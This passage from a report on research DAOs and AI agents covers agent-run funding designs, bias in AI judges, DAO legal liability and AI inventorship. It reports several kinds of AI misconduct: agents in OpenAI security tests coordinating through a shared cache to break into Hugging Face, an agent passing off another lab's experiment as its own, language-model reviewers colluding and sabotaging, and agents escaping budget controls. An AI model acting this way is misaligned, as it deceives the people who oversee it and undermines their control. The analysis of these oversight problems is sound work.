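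A DAO could instead limit the share of votes that agents may cast. Xia and colleagues found no DAO with such a limit, and enforcing one would require a reliable way to tell agents from people. Buterin's anonymous ballots would make that harder. Stewards would also make the quorum much less useful. They would meet a 5% threshold every time, so members could no longer defeat a weak proposal by ignoring it.

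### Research DAOs so far

None of the research DAOs described in this report counts an agent's vote on funding. ClawdLab's agents do vote, but only on results inside their own labs.

AI voters are rare in other DAOs too. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, classified 855 blockchain AI projects, in data since updated to September 2026. Only ten describe agents that take part in governance, and none of those named is a research DAO. Many more mention voting, but usually by people who buy the token. The count covers only traded tokens listed under AI, so it could miss a research DAO that had tried an agent voter on a small scale.

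AI reviews have no formal weight in these DAOs' funding decisions. The closest case was VitaLabs, where VitaDAO used Aubrai to help write questions for applicants, but there was no published rule for how the agent's view would count.

VitaDAO could test an agent voter at little risk. It already hides the tally until a vote closes, so it could publish the agent's choice alongside the result without influencing the vote. At its recent pace of about one proposal a month, recording thirty votes would take more than two years.

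## Proposals for agents that compete for research budgets

A voting agent chooses among projects that somebody else has proposed. Some researchers want agents to apply for the money as well, much as professors apply for grants, with other agents reviewing the applications.

Three recent proposals for agents that compete for research budgets differ most in who controls the money. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) gives control to one person, called the mayor. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), would spread control among many funders, investors and laboratories that trade with one another. *DeScAI* (Shilina, 2025) mostly leaves control with token holders, as in an ordinary DAO, but would let agents earn votes too.

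### A mayor with a pool of computing

In the mayor's "city", every agent belongs to a laboratory with a short research mandate. The only scarce resource is credit, counted in dollars of computing. ClawdLab's PI agent manages tasks inside one lab, but the PI agents here have to win credit before they can start:

1. The mayor publishes a call with a brief, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which labs to invite. The system sets the budget aside.
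2. Each PI in those labs either proposes a project with a method and a price, or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the last whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the budget, and unspent credit returns to the pool.
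5. Each winning PI directs a group of about a hundred agents, which do the work and return a report that traces every number to its source.

Some PIs are "skeptics". They apply for credit to replicate or refute other labs' results, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. The mayor can score proposals alongside the judges and rewrite their instructions, but doesn't tell any PI what to study.

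Asaria and colleagues argue that a large population of agents will organise itself whether or not its designers plan for it. Their example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests used a shared software cache as a message board and coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. They also doubt that a central planner could know in advance which research questions will produce useful results.

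### What the labs found

Asaria and colleagues have built such a city and count about 10,000 agents in it, of which a few hundred are principal investigators (PIs). The labs have filed roughly 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. No human had to intervene from the opening of a call for proposals to the first reports.

The mayor gave the city one broad aim, to improve the pretraining of language models. The labs converged on "growth", which means building a large model out of a smaller trained one. An early project found a small gain but couldn't settle whether to count the compute used to train the small model.

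A later call for proposals went to every lab. One that had taken no part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the small model's training towards the large model's computing total. It ran each method three times. The large model grown from the small one had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than the same model trained from scratch. This gap was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the from-scratch runs. Based on the usual relation between computing and quality, growing the model saved about 30% of the computing.

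Other labs tested the same claim and did not all agree, so the mayor has opened another call to settle it. The papers have had no outside review.

The system funded an expensive check by a lab with no stake in the first result, which human funders rarely do. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared the system with a planner or an unorganised swarm on equal computing, so it is unknown whether it performs better than either. Besides distributing money, the mayor had to read the labs' papers and decide which open question to fund, because each later call responded to those papers.

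The judges also need adjusting. The one assessing boldness scored proposals about 12 points lower than the others did, on a 100-point scale. If it takes 12 points off every proposal, the ranking and the funding stay the same. A wider spread in its scores would be a bigger problem, because they would then count for more in an average.

### Is control of the pool enough?

Asaria and colleagues call the pool "the natural point of human control". Agents that learned to improve their own institutions could rewrite the calls, the invitations and the judges' instructions, which are all text, but they could not enlarge the pool. This does not show that the pool is enough for human control, but whether it could be enough matters because no mayor can read everything that 10,000 agents write.

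The pool's main advantage is that the mayor can control spending without reading anything. If the mayor provides $100,000 of computing, the agents can't spend $200,000, however persuasive their proposals are. The mayor can also eventually stop all the work by adding no more.

But limiting spending, for example by halving the pool, would cut good research along with bad. An agent spends as much to misread a toxicity table as to read it correctly, and a dangerous experiment may cost less than a harmless one. To cut only the bad work, the mayor would have to identify it, normally by relying on AI judges and the agents' reports about themselves.

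The limit also works only if the accounts match what happens on the machines. In one project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. A credit ledger wouldn't reveal this, because the agent didn't need to spend credit on that experiment. Agents that could reach computers outside the city could escape the limit altogether.

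A mayor who read a random sample of the reports would have much better control. Suppose 4 of 40 reports contain a serious error. Reading five gives a 43% chance of finding at least one of them, and reading ten gives 70%, provided the mayor recognises an error on sight. If each lab received half its money at the start and half after this check, the mayor could act on what the sample showed. Controlling the budget is a good way to stop work in an emergency, but the mayor needs to read some of the reports to use it to guide the research.

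### Markets instead of a mayor

The DeepMind proposal grew out of an earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes "sandbox economies", markets for agents that are at least partly separate from the human economy. The separation is meant to stop a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading to the human economy. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" on the stock market. Every user's agent might start with the same amount of a special currency and bid for shared resources such as computing. The auction would be fair if no user preferred what another user's agent had bought, although more capable agents might still bid better. AI monitors would watch the trading, automated adjudicators could freeze suspicious transactions, and people would review only the hardest cases.

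In the 2026 paper, Tomašev and colleagues apply similar ideas to science. They expect science as a whole to face Science Beach's problem of having more hypotheses than anyone can afford to test. An agent with an idea for treating hearing loss would take it through four stages:

1. It records a hash of its prompt, background material and experimental plan, to prove when the idea existed.
2. Independent AI critics bet credits on whether the idea is sound and practical, which gives it a price.
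3. The idea becomes an IP-NFT, and a laboratory can license it.
4. If the laboratory confirms the idea, a smart contract pays the agent that proposed it.

The rest of the proposal surrounds this market with institutions. Each would need something in practice that is hard to supply.

| Part | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Setting priorities through bets | Critics that think differently, checks on who runs them, and experiments that eventually settle the bets |
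| Automatic payment for results | Laboratory instruments that sign their raw data, and proof that the right sample was in the machine |
| A market for failed experiments | A common format for describing experiments, and deposits that sellers lose if an audit finds fake data |
| Paid replication | Part of a discovery's income held back until an independent laboratory repeats it |
| Support for basic research | Public computing reserves, and a way to measure long-term value for later rewards |
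| Sharing credit | A log of every person, agent and dataset involved, and an affordable rule for dividing the income |
| Accountability and liability | Records of who did what and why, contract terms for failures, and experts with time to investigate |

The market for failures would depend on everyone describing experiments in the same way. Agents would compare hashes to check whether somebody had already tried their experiment. But if one plan specified 10 milligrams and the other 0.01 grams, the hashes would differ and the system would miss the match. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem, and they acknowledge that deposits favour rich institutions, which can afford to lock up money for longer.

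A simpler weakness of the automatic payment is that it relies on income that doesn't exist yet. When a laboratory confirms that a molecule binds its target, nobody has sold a drug that could generate a royalty, so someone has to provide the money beforehand. Rewarding valuable research years later has the same drawback, because the laboratory needs money to run its experiments now. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to keep ordinary public grants and supplement them with later rewards.

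No single person could stop this economy by cutting off one source of funding. That protects researchers from a bad mayor and helps unusual ideas find a backer. But a dangerous project could also look for money elsewhere after being rejected, so safety would depend on rules that every laboratory followed. Money would still shape the science. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that results may come to depend on computing budgets without anyone having decided this. The public computing reserves would be a deliberate effort to counter that dependence.

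People would approve the larger requests for those reserves and any that the evaluating system was unsure about. As with BIOS's gatekeeper, a confident mistake on a small request would get through without human review. Tomašev and colleagues concede that it may become infeasible for any scientist to review much of the output in their own field. Their plan is a design, and the complete market has not been tested.

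### Five layers and fourteen projects

Shilina's framework has a similar aim but puts more trust in blockchain rules. It has five layers, which she calls strata:

- Provenance: permanent records of data, prompts and results.
- Value: tokens, deposits and bets that reward useful work.
- Agents: the software or people that propose, repeat and criticise research.
- Verification: replications, cryptographic proofs and formal challenges.
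- Governance: votes, rule changes and the settling of disputes.

The central actors are "self-sovereign scientific agents". Each has a cryptographic identity, a public record of its actions and a deposit it can lose. One might search the literature, another might rerun experiments, and a third might look for fraud. Agents with a good record could gain voting rights, so they might vote on the rules that determine their own pay. In the mayor's city, the agents at least do not control the size of the budget.

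Each scientific claim would get a reliability score, a weighted sum of its marks on the five layers. With equal weights, a claim that nobody has replicated could still score 0.72, with 0.9 on four layers and zero for verification. Shilina stresses that the score measures procedure and doesn't guarantee truth. She would let each field set its own weights, but an experimental field would do better to require a minimum mark for replication.

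Shilina reviewed 14 projects, including VitaDAO, ValleyDAO's Phlo and ResearchHub, and concluded that the framework "is not speculative: its core components are already deployed." She found the first three layers working in many of them. Verification was the bottleneck, governance was mostly ordinary token voting, and no project had all five layers fully working. None of the projects took away deposits for scientific claims that turned out to be false.

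The claim of deployment is weaker than it sounds. Projects were eligible only if they had code or contracts on a public ledger, AI doing substantial scientific work, and active governance or incentives, so it isn't surprising that they had records, rewards and agents. At VitaDAO, the "agents" were still mainly human experts in June 2025.

Shilina hypothesises that such systems will verify ideas faster, support a wider range of them and make results easier to reproduce. She says all three hypotheses "remain untested", although she later finds support "in pockets" for the first. Her evidence includes VitaDAO's ability to fund a proposal within weeks, but that measures how quickly an idea gets money, not how quickly it is verified. The mouse study VitaDAO funded in 2024 isn't due to have significant results until 2028.

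### Dividing 100 units among four agents

All three designs need somebody to judge competing proposals, and that judge can be biased. Suppose a research DAO has 100 units of computing and four PI agents, A to D. Each project needs 50 units, so only two can go ahead. A fair review would score the proposals 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the two with the highest average scores win.

| Who reviews | A | B | C | D | Winners |
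|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, independent judges | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | A and B |
| The applicants score one another, and C gives B only 30 | 80 | 57 | 60 | 50 | A and C |
| The applicants score one another, and C and D give each other 100 and their rivals 30 | 47 | 43 | 73 | 67 | C and D |
| Three judges share a model that adds 15 points to C | 80 | 70 | 75 | 50 | A and C |
| Three judges use different models, and one adds 15 points to C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 50 | A and B |

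One dishonest score is enough to move 50 units from B to C. If C and D cooperate, the two weakest projects receive the entire budget. Using the median score would prevent manipulation by C alone, but not by C and D together.

Simulations in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) suggest that reviewers become competitors when review scores decide who gets access, and that collusion and sabotage then reinforce each other. Language-model agents also engaged in sabotage linked to group membership, which the payoffs alone didn't predict. Letting reviewers bid for the papers they want to judge undoes much of the protection that random assignment provides.

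The evidence on shared models is more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments to judges' uncertainty about the right answer, so the 15-point bonus in the table may be too large.

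AI judges may also prefer AI writing in general. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), two AI reviewers gave AI-written proposals an average score of about 4.4 and human-written ones about 3.5, while human reviewers gave both about 3.5. Neither AI favoured its own maker's model. If only four agents were competing, this preference would affect all of them about equally, but in a funding pool shared with human scientists it would move money from people to agents.

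### Protecting the allocation

The simplest remedy is to keep applicants off the panel, as Asaria and colleagues do. Their judges and applicants also never exchange messages, which makes it harder for C and a judge to make a deal. Running all three judges on one model doesn't help, and Asaria and colleagues regard three judge personas as a minimum. Using different models would reduce the effect of one model's bias, as the table's last row shows. The choice of models still matters, because *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with expert rankings varied substantially with the model and the prompt.

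For replication audits, Tomašev and colleagues suggest choosing auditors at random, hiding the proposer's identity and keeping each auditor's verdict secret from the others until the end. The same rules would suit grant reviews. Reviewers might still favour a familiar writing style, though, even with names hidden.

Shilina proposes making agents put down a deposit that they lose if later replications contradict them, and paying other agents to look for cheating. This could catch C if C's own project failed, but it wouldn't reveal the unfair score that C gave B, because B's project never ran.

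Asaria and colleagues also suggest a lottery among proposals near the funding line, mainly to stop established winners from accumulating credit. Suppose the DAO funds the top proposal and draws the second winner from those no more than five points behind second place. When C alone sabotages, B would have a 50% chance instead of none. The lottery wouldn't help when C and D both sabotage, because A would be 20 points behind. It would also give C an undeserved chance in the last row, where the panel had chosen correctly. And if AI reviewers bunch their scores, as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports of fully AI-generated reviews, nearly every proposal could end up in the draw.

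It is uncertain how far early winners pull ahead. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 40,000 researchers and found that narrowly winning early funding gave no significant advantage over the next three years. Resources still became concentrated, and nearly half of the researchers ran out of them. Repeated resubmission also raised the number of reviews per reviewer from about two to 6.64.

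Agents could make that load much heavier, since they can write more proposals with almost no effort. One small call in the mayor's city drew nearly a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a limit per lab or a quick first screening. A limit per lab would be fairest to poorer applicants, as long as one operator couldn't get around it by creating more labs.

The system has to enforce such rules, because instructions alone may not work. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50% to 5.6% of runs, while telling the agents not to collude did not reliably help. A person could also score a few randomly chosen proposals before seeing the panel's scores. If that person gave B's proposal 70, C's score of 30 would be hard to explain.

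## Who is legally answerable for what an agent does

Cutting off an agent's budget prevents further expensive mistakes, but somebody still has to pay for those it has already made. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Anyone who loses money because of an agent has to claim the money from a human being or a registered body.

In March 2026, holders of the VITA-FAST token approved a legal structure for one of VitaDAO's projects, the Korolchuk Lab's research on autophagy. It consists of an association for the token holders and a company to handle the money. Holders cast about 133,500 tokens in favour, ten times the quorum, and none against.

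### Two bodies for one project

The association would be a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, a legal form that the US state of Wyoming created for groups such as DAOs. Everyone who holds a VITA-FAST token would automatically be a member, and members who only vote would not have to prove their identity. The limited liability company (LLC) would hold the treasury, license the research and sell shares to investors.

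The rules for DUNAs explain the split. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024), a DUNA may earn profits but must spend them on its nonprofit purpose and can't pay dividends, so investors who want a return have to buy into the LLC. VITA-FAST also keeps the treasury out of the DUNA to reduce the risk that regulators treat the tokens as securities.

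The DUNA protects token holders because it is a legal entity separate from its members. Members don't owe its debts "merely because" they are members, and a judgment against the association is not a judgment against them. The word "merely" limits this protection. A member isn't liable for voting for a bad study, but can be liable for lying to a buyer about it.

A claimant would deliver the court papers to the DUNA's appointed representative or an administrator, or to any member if neither could be found. But winning would bring in little money, because this DUNA has no treasury. The claimant would do better to sue the LLC, which holds the funds and runs the business. The LLC's owners would normally lose only what they had invested.

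VitaDAO expects to hold most of the LLC's voting shares through Vitality Now, its Swiss association. It would then control the treasury without being liable for the LLC's debts. The LLC would have to follow token holders' votes only if a contract or its own rules required it to.

The protection could also fail if the DUNA was never properly formed. A DUNA needs at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose, but it doesn't have to register with the state. Nouns DAO's *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association* (2025) warns that without registration, a claimant can argue that the DUNA doesn't exist, and members then have to argue the facts in court. Nouns DAO, which became a DUNA in 2024, asked Wyoming for an optional register. The state's amendments, in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), didn't add one.

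### The "ministerial agent" is not an AI

A DUNA needs somebody to open bank accounts, hire lawyers and file tax forms. VITA-FAST planned to give this work to a "ministerial agent", an ordinary person or organisation that carries out other people's decisions without making policy, but had not yet chosen one.

The exchange Uniswap, whose DAO adopted a DUNA in September 2025, has published a contract for this job. Under the Uniswap Foundation's *DUNI Ministerial Agent Agreement*, the foundation receives $100 a month, plus any extra pay for particular tasks. It owes the DUNA loyalty and due care, and when it moves money it has a fiduciary duty to put the DUNA's interests before its own. It must compensate the DUNA if it breaks its promises about how it will do the work, and it can't pass its duties to anyone else without written consent.

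A DUNA can't simply appoint an AI agent as its administrator. According to the Uniswap Foundation's *DUNI Summary of Association Agreement*, an administrator or agent has to accept the role in writing, and software can't make a binding promise of its own. Wyoming law also defines an administrator as a "person", a term that covers individuals, companies and other legal entities. An administrator could use an AI agent as a tool but would remain responsible for the work.

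### How Aubrai's plan differs

Aubrai's plan also has two bodies, but they divide the work differently.

| | VITA-FAST | Aubrai |
|---|---|---|
| Body that carries out votes | Wyoming DUNA, with the LLC running the business | Swiss association |
| Are token holders members? | Yes, automatically | The plan doesn't make them members |
| Who holds the money? | The LLC | A wallet with six signers |
| Who holds the research rights? | The LLC, under licence | An American LLC, as owner |

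In zeusxbt.eth's plan, the Swiss association's bylaws would require its members to follow token votes "within legal bounds", so they could refuse an unlawful instruction. Swiss associations normally pay their debts from their own assets, which protects their members, but AUBRAI holders may not be members. A claimant could still argue that the token holders were running a business together outside the association. VITA-FAST's holders could cite a statute against that argument.

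VitaRNA's *VRNAP5* proposed giving Vitality Now, the model for Aubrai's association, ownership of the Irish company that issues the VITARNA token and holds the IP-NFT for ARTAN's therapy. An American buyer with a complaint would then be dealing with an Irish company whose Swiss owner takes instructions from anonymous voters.

### Without a legal wrapper

A DAO may have a legal form without registering one. US courts can treat people who run a business together for profit as a general partnership, even if they never signed anything. Each partner is then personally liable for the partnership's debts.

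The first of three cases followed a theft from users of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading service. According to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023), some users sued for negligence, arguing that everyone who held bZx's governance token was a partner. A federal court in California let the claim go forward. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* explains that on this theory the holders would be jointly and severally liable. A victim who had lost $75,000 could collect the whole sum from one holder, who would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

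bZx's successor, Ooki DAO, was the defendant in the second case. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, accused it of running an illegal trading platform. The regulator took the view that anyone who votes with their tokens has joined the association, as Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* reports. In June 2023, the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading, according to the CFTC (2023). It also held that a DAO is a "person" that can break commodities law, as Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) notes.

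Nobody defended Ooki DAO in court, perhaps because anyone who appeared might have shown that they were a member and become personally liable, as a lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests. Because the DAO lost by default, the ruling carries little weight as a precedent. The court imposed the penalty on the DAO itself, so it didn't have to decide which token holders would pay.

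Lido DAO, the defendant in the third case, runs a service for earning rewards on cryptocurrency. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's token, claimed that the DAO was a partnership and that its big investors were liable as partners. Lido did find a company, Dolphin CL, to appear for it, and a Lido proposal asked token holders to fund Dolphin to argue that the DAO was not a legal entity. Dolphin argued that Lido was only software. In November 2024, the judge rejected this and described Lido's conduct as "the actions of an entity run by people", according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* on Eric Goldman's blog.

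Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that the judge allowed the claims against three investors to continue because Samuels had alleged that they took, or meant to take, an active part in management. It is unclear how a court would separate small holders from big investors when every token carries a vote, a question raised on Eric Goldman's blog. A holder who votes twice a year presumably runs less risk than one who negotiates contracts, but nobody knows how much participation makes a holder liable.

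These rulings are still the main guidance in 2026, though both bZx and Lido were early decisions on whether a case could continue. A lawyer interviewed by DL News said the Lido decision sets no precedent, and the judge accepted that later evidence might clear the investors. The latest item in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* dates from January 2025 and concerns which lawyers should lead the case. In November 2026, *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO* (Hoppe, 2026) warned that people who run a DAO without a legal wrapper risk their own money.

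A partnership has to be a business for profit, so research DAOs have a possible defence that Lido lacked. Samuels alleged that Lido planned to share its revenue with token holders. A DAO that only gives grants could deny any such plan, but one that sells IP tokens with a share in the proceeds would find that harder.

### Three mistakes by one agent

Suppose the hearing-loss DAO from the start of this report has set up a DUNA and an LLC like VITA-FAST's, and now has a more powerful agent. The operator is the person who runs the agent and sets its instructions, and the developer is whoever built it.

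The table shows where ordinary US rules on contracts and negligence would probably lead. "Unsettled" means that a court could reasonably go either way.

| | Sends $75,000 to the wrong project | Publishes a false result that others fund | Proposes an unsafe experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Liable if the permissions or instructions were careless | Liable if careless in publishing it; unsettled if the agent posted alone | Unsettled if experts later approved the plan |
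| Developer | Unsettled; depends on the defect and the contract | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Token holders | Protected by the DUNA | Protected, unless they promoted the result | Protected, unless they took part in the wrong themselves |
| Signers | Liable if they had a duty to check the payment | Probably not liable for the payment alone | Liable if they knew of the danger; otherwise unsettled |
| Laboratory | Has to return money it received by mistake | Liable if it supplied or endorsed the result | The most likely to be liable |

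#### The wrong payment

The LLC bears the loss first because it was the LLC's money. It can ask for the $75,000 back, and a recipient with no right to the money would normally have to return it. If the money went to an anonymous wallet, no bank can reverse the transfer.

The LLC would then look for someone who should have prevented the mistake. If four people signed a payment that the agent had prepared, they could have compared the address with the one in the vote. Whether they had a duty to the LLC to do so depends on what they had agreed to do, which is uncertain for unpaid volunteers. If the agent could pay without their signatures, the LLC would ask who gave it that power and whether they set a sensible limit.

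A contract like Uniswap's would make this much clearer, because the organisation that moves the money accepts a fiduciary duty and can't blame its software. But Wyoming also lets a DUNA's rules remove an administrator's liability to the association for ordinary carelessness, though not for intentional harm. A DUNA that paid its own grants under such rules might have no one to recover carelessly lost money from.

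Claims against the developer are difficult because the claimant must prove what caused the loss. Xia and colleagues describe a $1.78 million loss at Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, after someone set up a price feed incorrectly. A label on a related code change showed that an AI tool had helped to write it, yet Moonwell's official report didn't attribute the loss to AI-generated code. The hearing-loss DAO would likewise have to show that a fault in the agent, rather than a bad instruction, sent the money to the wrong place.

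#### The false result

Suppose the agent misreads the data and announces that a drug has regrown ear cells in mice, and 400 people each buy $500 of IP tokens as a result. The buyers would probably sue the LLC that sold the tokens and the people who repeated the claim. Their case would depend on what those people had checked. An audit log like ClawdLab's might show where it went wrong, but the buyers would still need to know who operated the agent.

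The closest real case involves ai16z, a project launched in 2024 as an investment fund that an AI agent would manage. In April 2026, a buyer of its token sued the company Eliza Labs, its founder Shaw Walters, another individual and the DAO, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. The buyer alleged that people had secretly controlled the supposedly autonomous agent, and brought claims that included false advertising and negligent misrepresentation.

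Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that the project settled in August by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds. No court decided whether the allegations were true, but the case shows that exaggerating an agent's independence is itself a legal risk. A research DAO that advertises an autonomous scientist while its staff choose the questions could face the same complaint.

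The hearing-loss buyers might have trouble suing together. Members of Uniswap's DUNA waive the right to bring a class action over disputes arising from its agreement, according to the Uniswap Foundation. If a similar clause covered the IP tokens, 400 people would each have to sue separately over $500, and most would give up. The buyers might have an easier claim if the tokens were unregistered securities, since the seller could then be liable even if every announcement had been true. Whether a particular IP token is a security depends on its terms and on how the DAO sold it.

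#### The unsafe experiment

In the last case, the agent proposes giving patients a drug dose that damages the kidneys. The proposal harms no one until people approve it and a laboratory gives the drug, so an injured patient would sue the laboratory and its principal investigator first. A trial in patients normally needs approval from an ethics committee and often from a drug regulator, and the investigator still has those duties when software chose the dose.

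The LLC could share the liability as the study's sponsor, especially if it knew of a warning and withheld it. The laboratory's contract might require the LLC to cover such claims, but the LLC can pay only what its treasury and insurance allow. Signers who only released an approved payment have a better defence than signers who had read the toxicity report.

Token holders who voted for the study would normally be protected from civil claims. The DUNA wouldn't protect anyone from criminal charges, as noted in a reply in *Establish Uniswap Governance as “DUNI,” a Wyoming DUNA*. According to the same reply, administrators would probably refuse to carry out a clearly unlawful vote, which would give the hearing-loss DAO one more chance to stop the trial.

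The operator's position is the least certain. An operator who suggested the dose to a team of experts could argue that the experts made the decision. That argument is weaker if the agent ordered the work from an automated laboratory with no expert in between. The order would then look like the operator's own, and a court would have to decide how much checking the laboratory was obliged to do for a customer that was a program.

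### Who invented what the agent found

IP tokens are worth much less if nobody can own the invention behind them. An earlier VITA-FAST proposal included a plan to patent one to ten of its compounds. In the United States, such a patent needs a human inventor.

The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) replaced guidance from February 2024. It relies on a 2022 ruling, *Thaler v. Vidal*, in which a federal appeals court held that only people can be inventors. Examiners must reject every claim in an application that names an AI system as an inventor. They treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database.

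The test is "conception", which means a person must have formed a definite idea of the complete invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. If several people worked on the invention, each inventor must have made a significant contribution, and explaining well-known science to the others doesn't count.

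PeptAI's agent, for example, chose the 18 amino acids of OX2R-004. A person who had only asked for a peptide that activates the orexin receptor would have supplied a goal, which does not count as conception. If no person did more than that, the peptide might have no inventor under US law. Someone who decided which two amino acids to change in the later version would have a better claim to have invented that version.

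Some lawyers think people can qualify as inventors more easily than this suggests. According to Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, it may now be enough to recognise a valuable result among an AI's outputs, customise the system or write an insightful prompt. That reading is generous, because the test requires a person to have the complete invention in mind. Examiners follow the guidance, but courts decide whether a patent is valid.

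The patent office normally assumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. A weak claim to inventorship could therefore go unnoticed until a competitor had a reason to attack it, probably after the drug became valuable, and IP token holders would learn of the problem only then. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what people contributed. This gives a research DAO a practical reason to keep human checkpoints. A chemist who studies an agent's candidates and redesigns one creates evidence of human invention, while having an agent run the whole process alone creates evidence against it.

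A timestamp doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Aubrai records a hypothesis on 1 March that clearing aged cells from the thymus would rejuvenate the immune system, and in June a chemist designs a molecule that does it. The proof-of-invention token dates the text, but it doesn't show that any person had conceived the molecule by March. The hypothesis also reads more like a research plan than an invention.

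The record could still help in a dispute over who copied whom, particularly if it included the researcher's messages. But if the hypothesis was public, an examiner could cite it as a reason the later molecule was obvious. It is less clear how much weight a machine's untested suggestion should carry when a forum holds thousands of them.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. A victim could then claim compensation from the robot without proving which human was at fault. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. They argued that a company can be a legal person because people represent and direct it, which would not be true of a robot.

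The objection is convincing for research DAOs. An agent could pay only what was in its wallet, and its operator might use the agent's separate legal status to avoid paying the rest. Personhood could work better if the law also required each agent to carry enough insurance, but it could require the operator to insure the agent without making the agent a person.

Nouns DAO, which has its own experimental governance agent, made a more modest request. It asked Wyoming to expressly allow AI agents in the administration and governance of DUNAs, provided that human members could override them or withdraw their authority. The 2026 amendments, in force since 1 July, don't mention AI.
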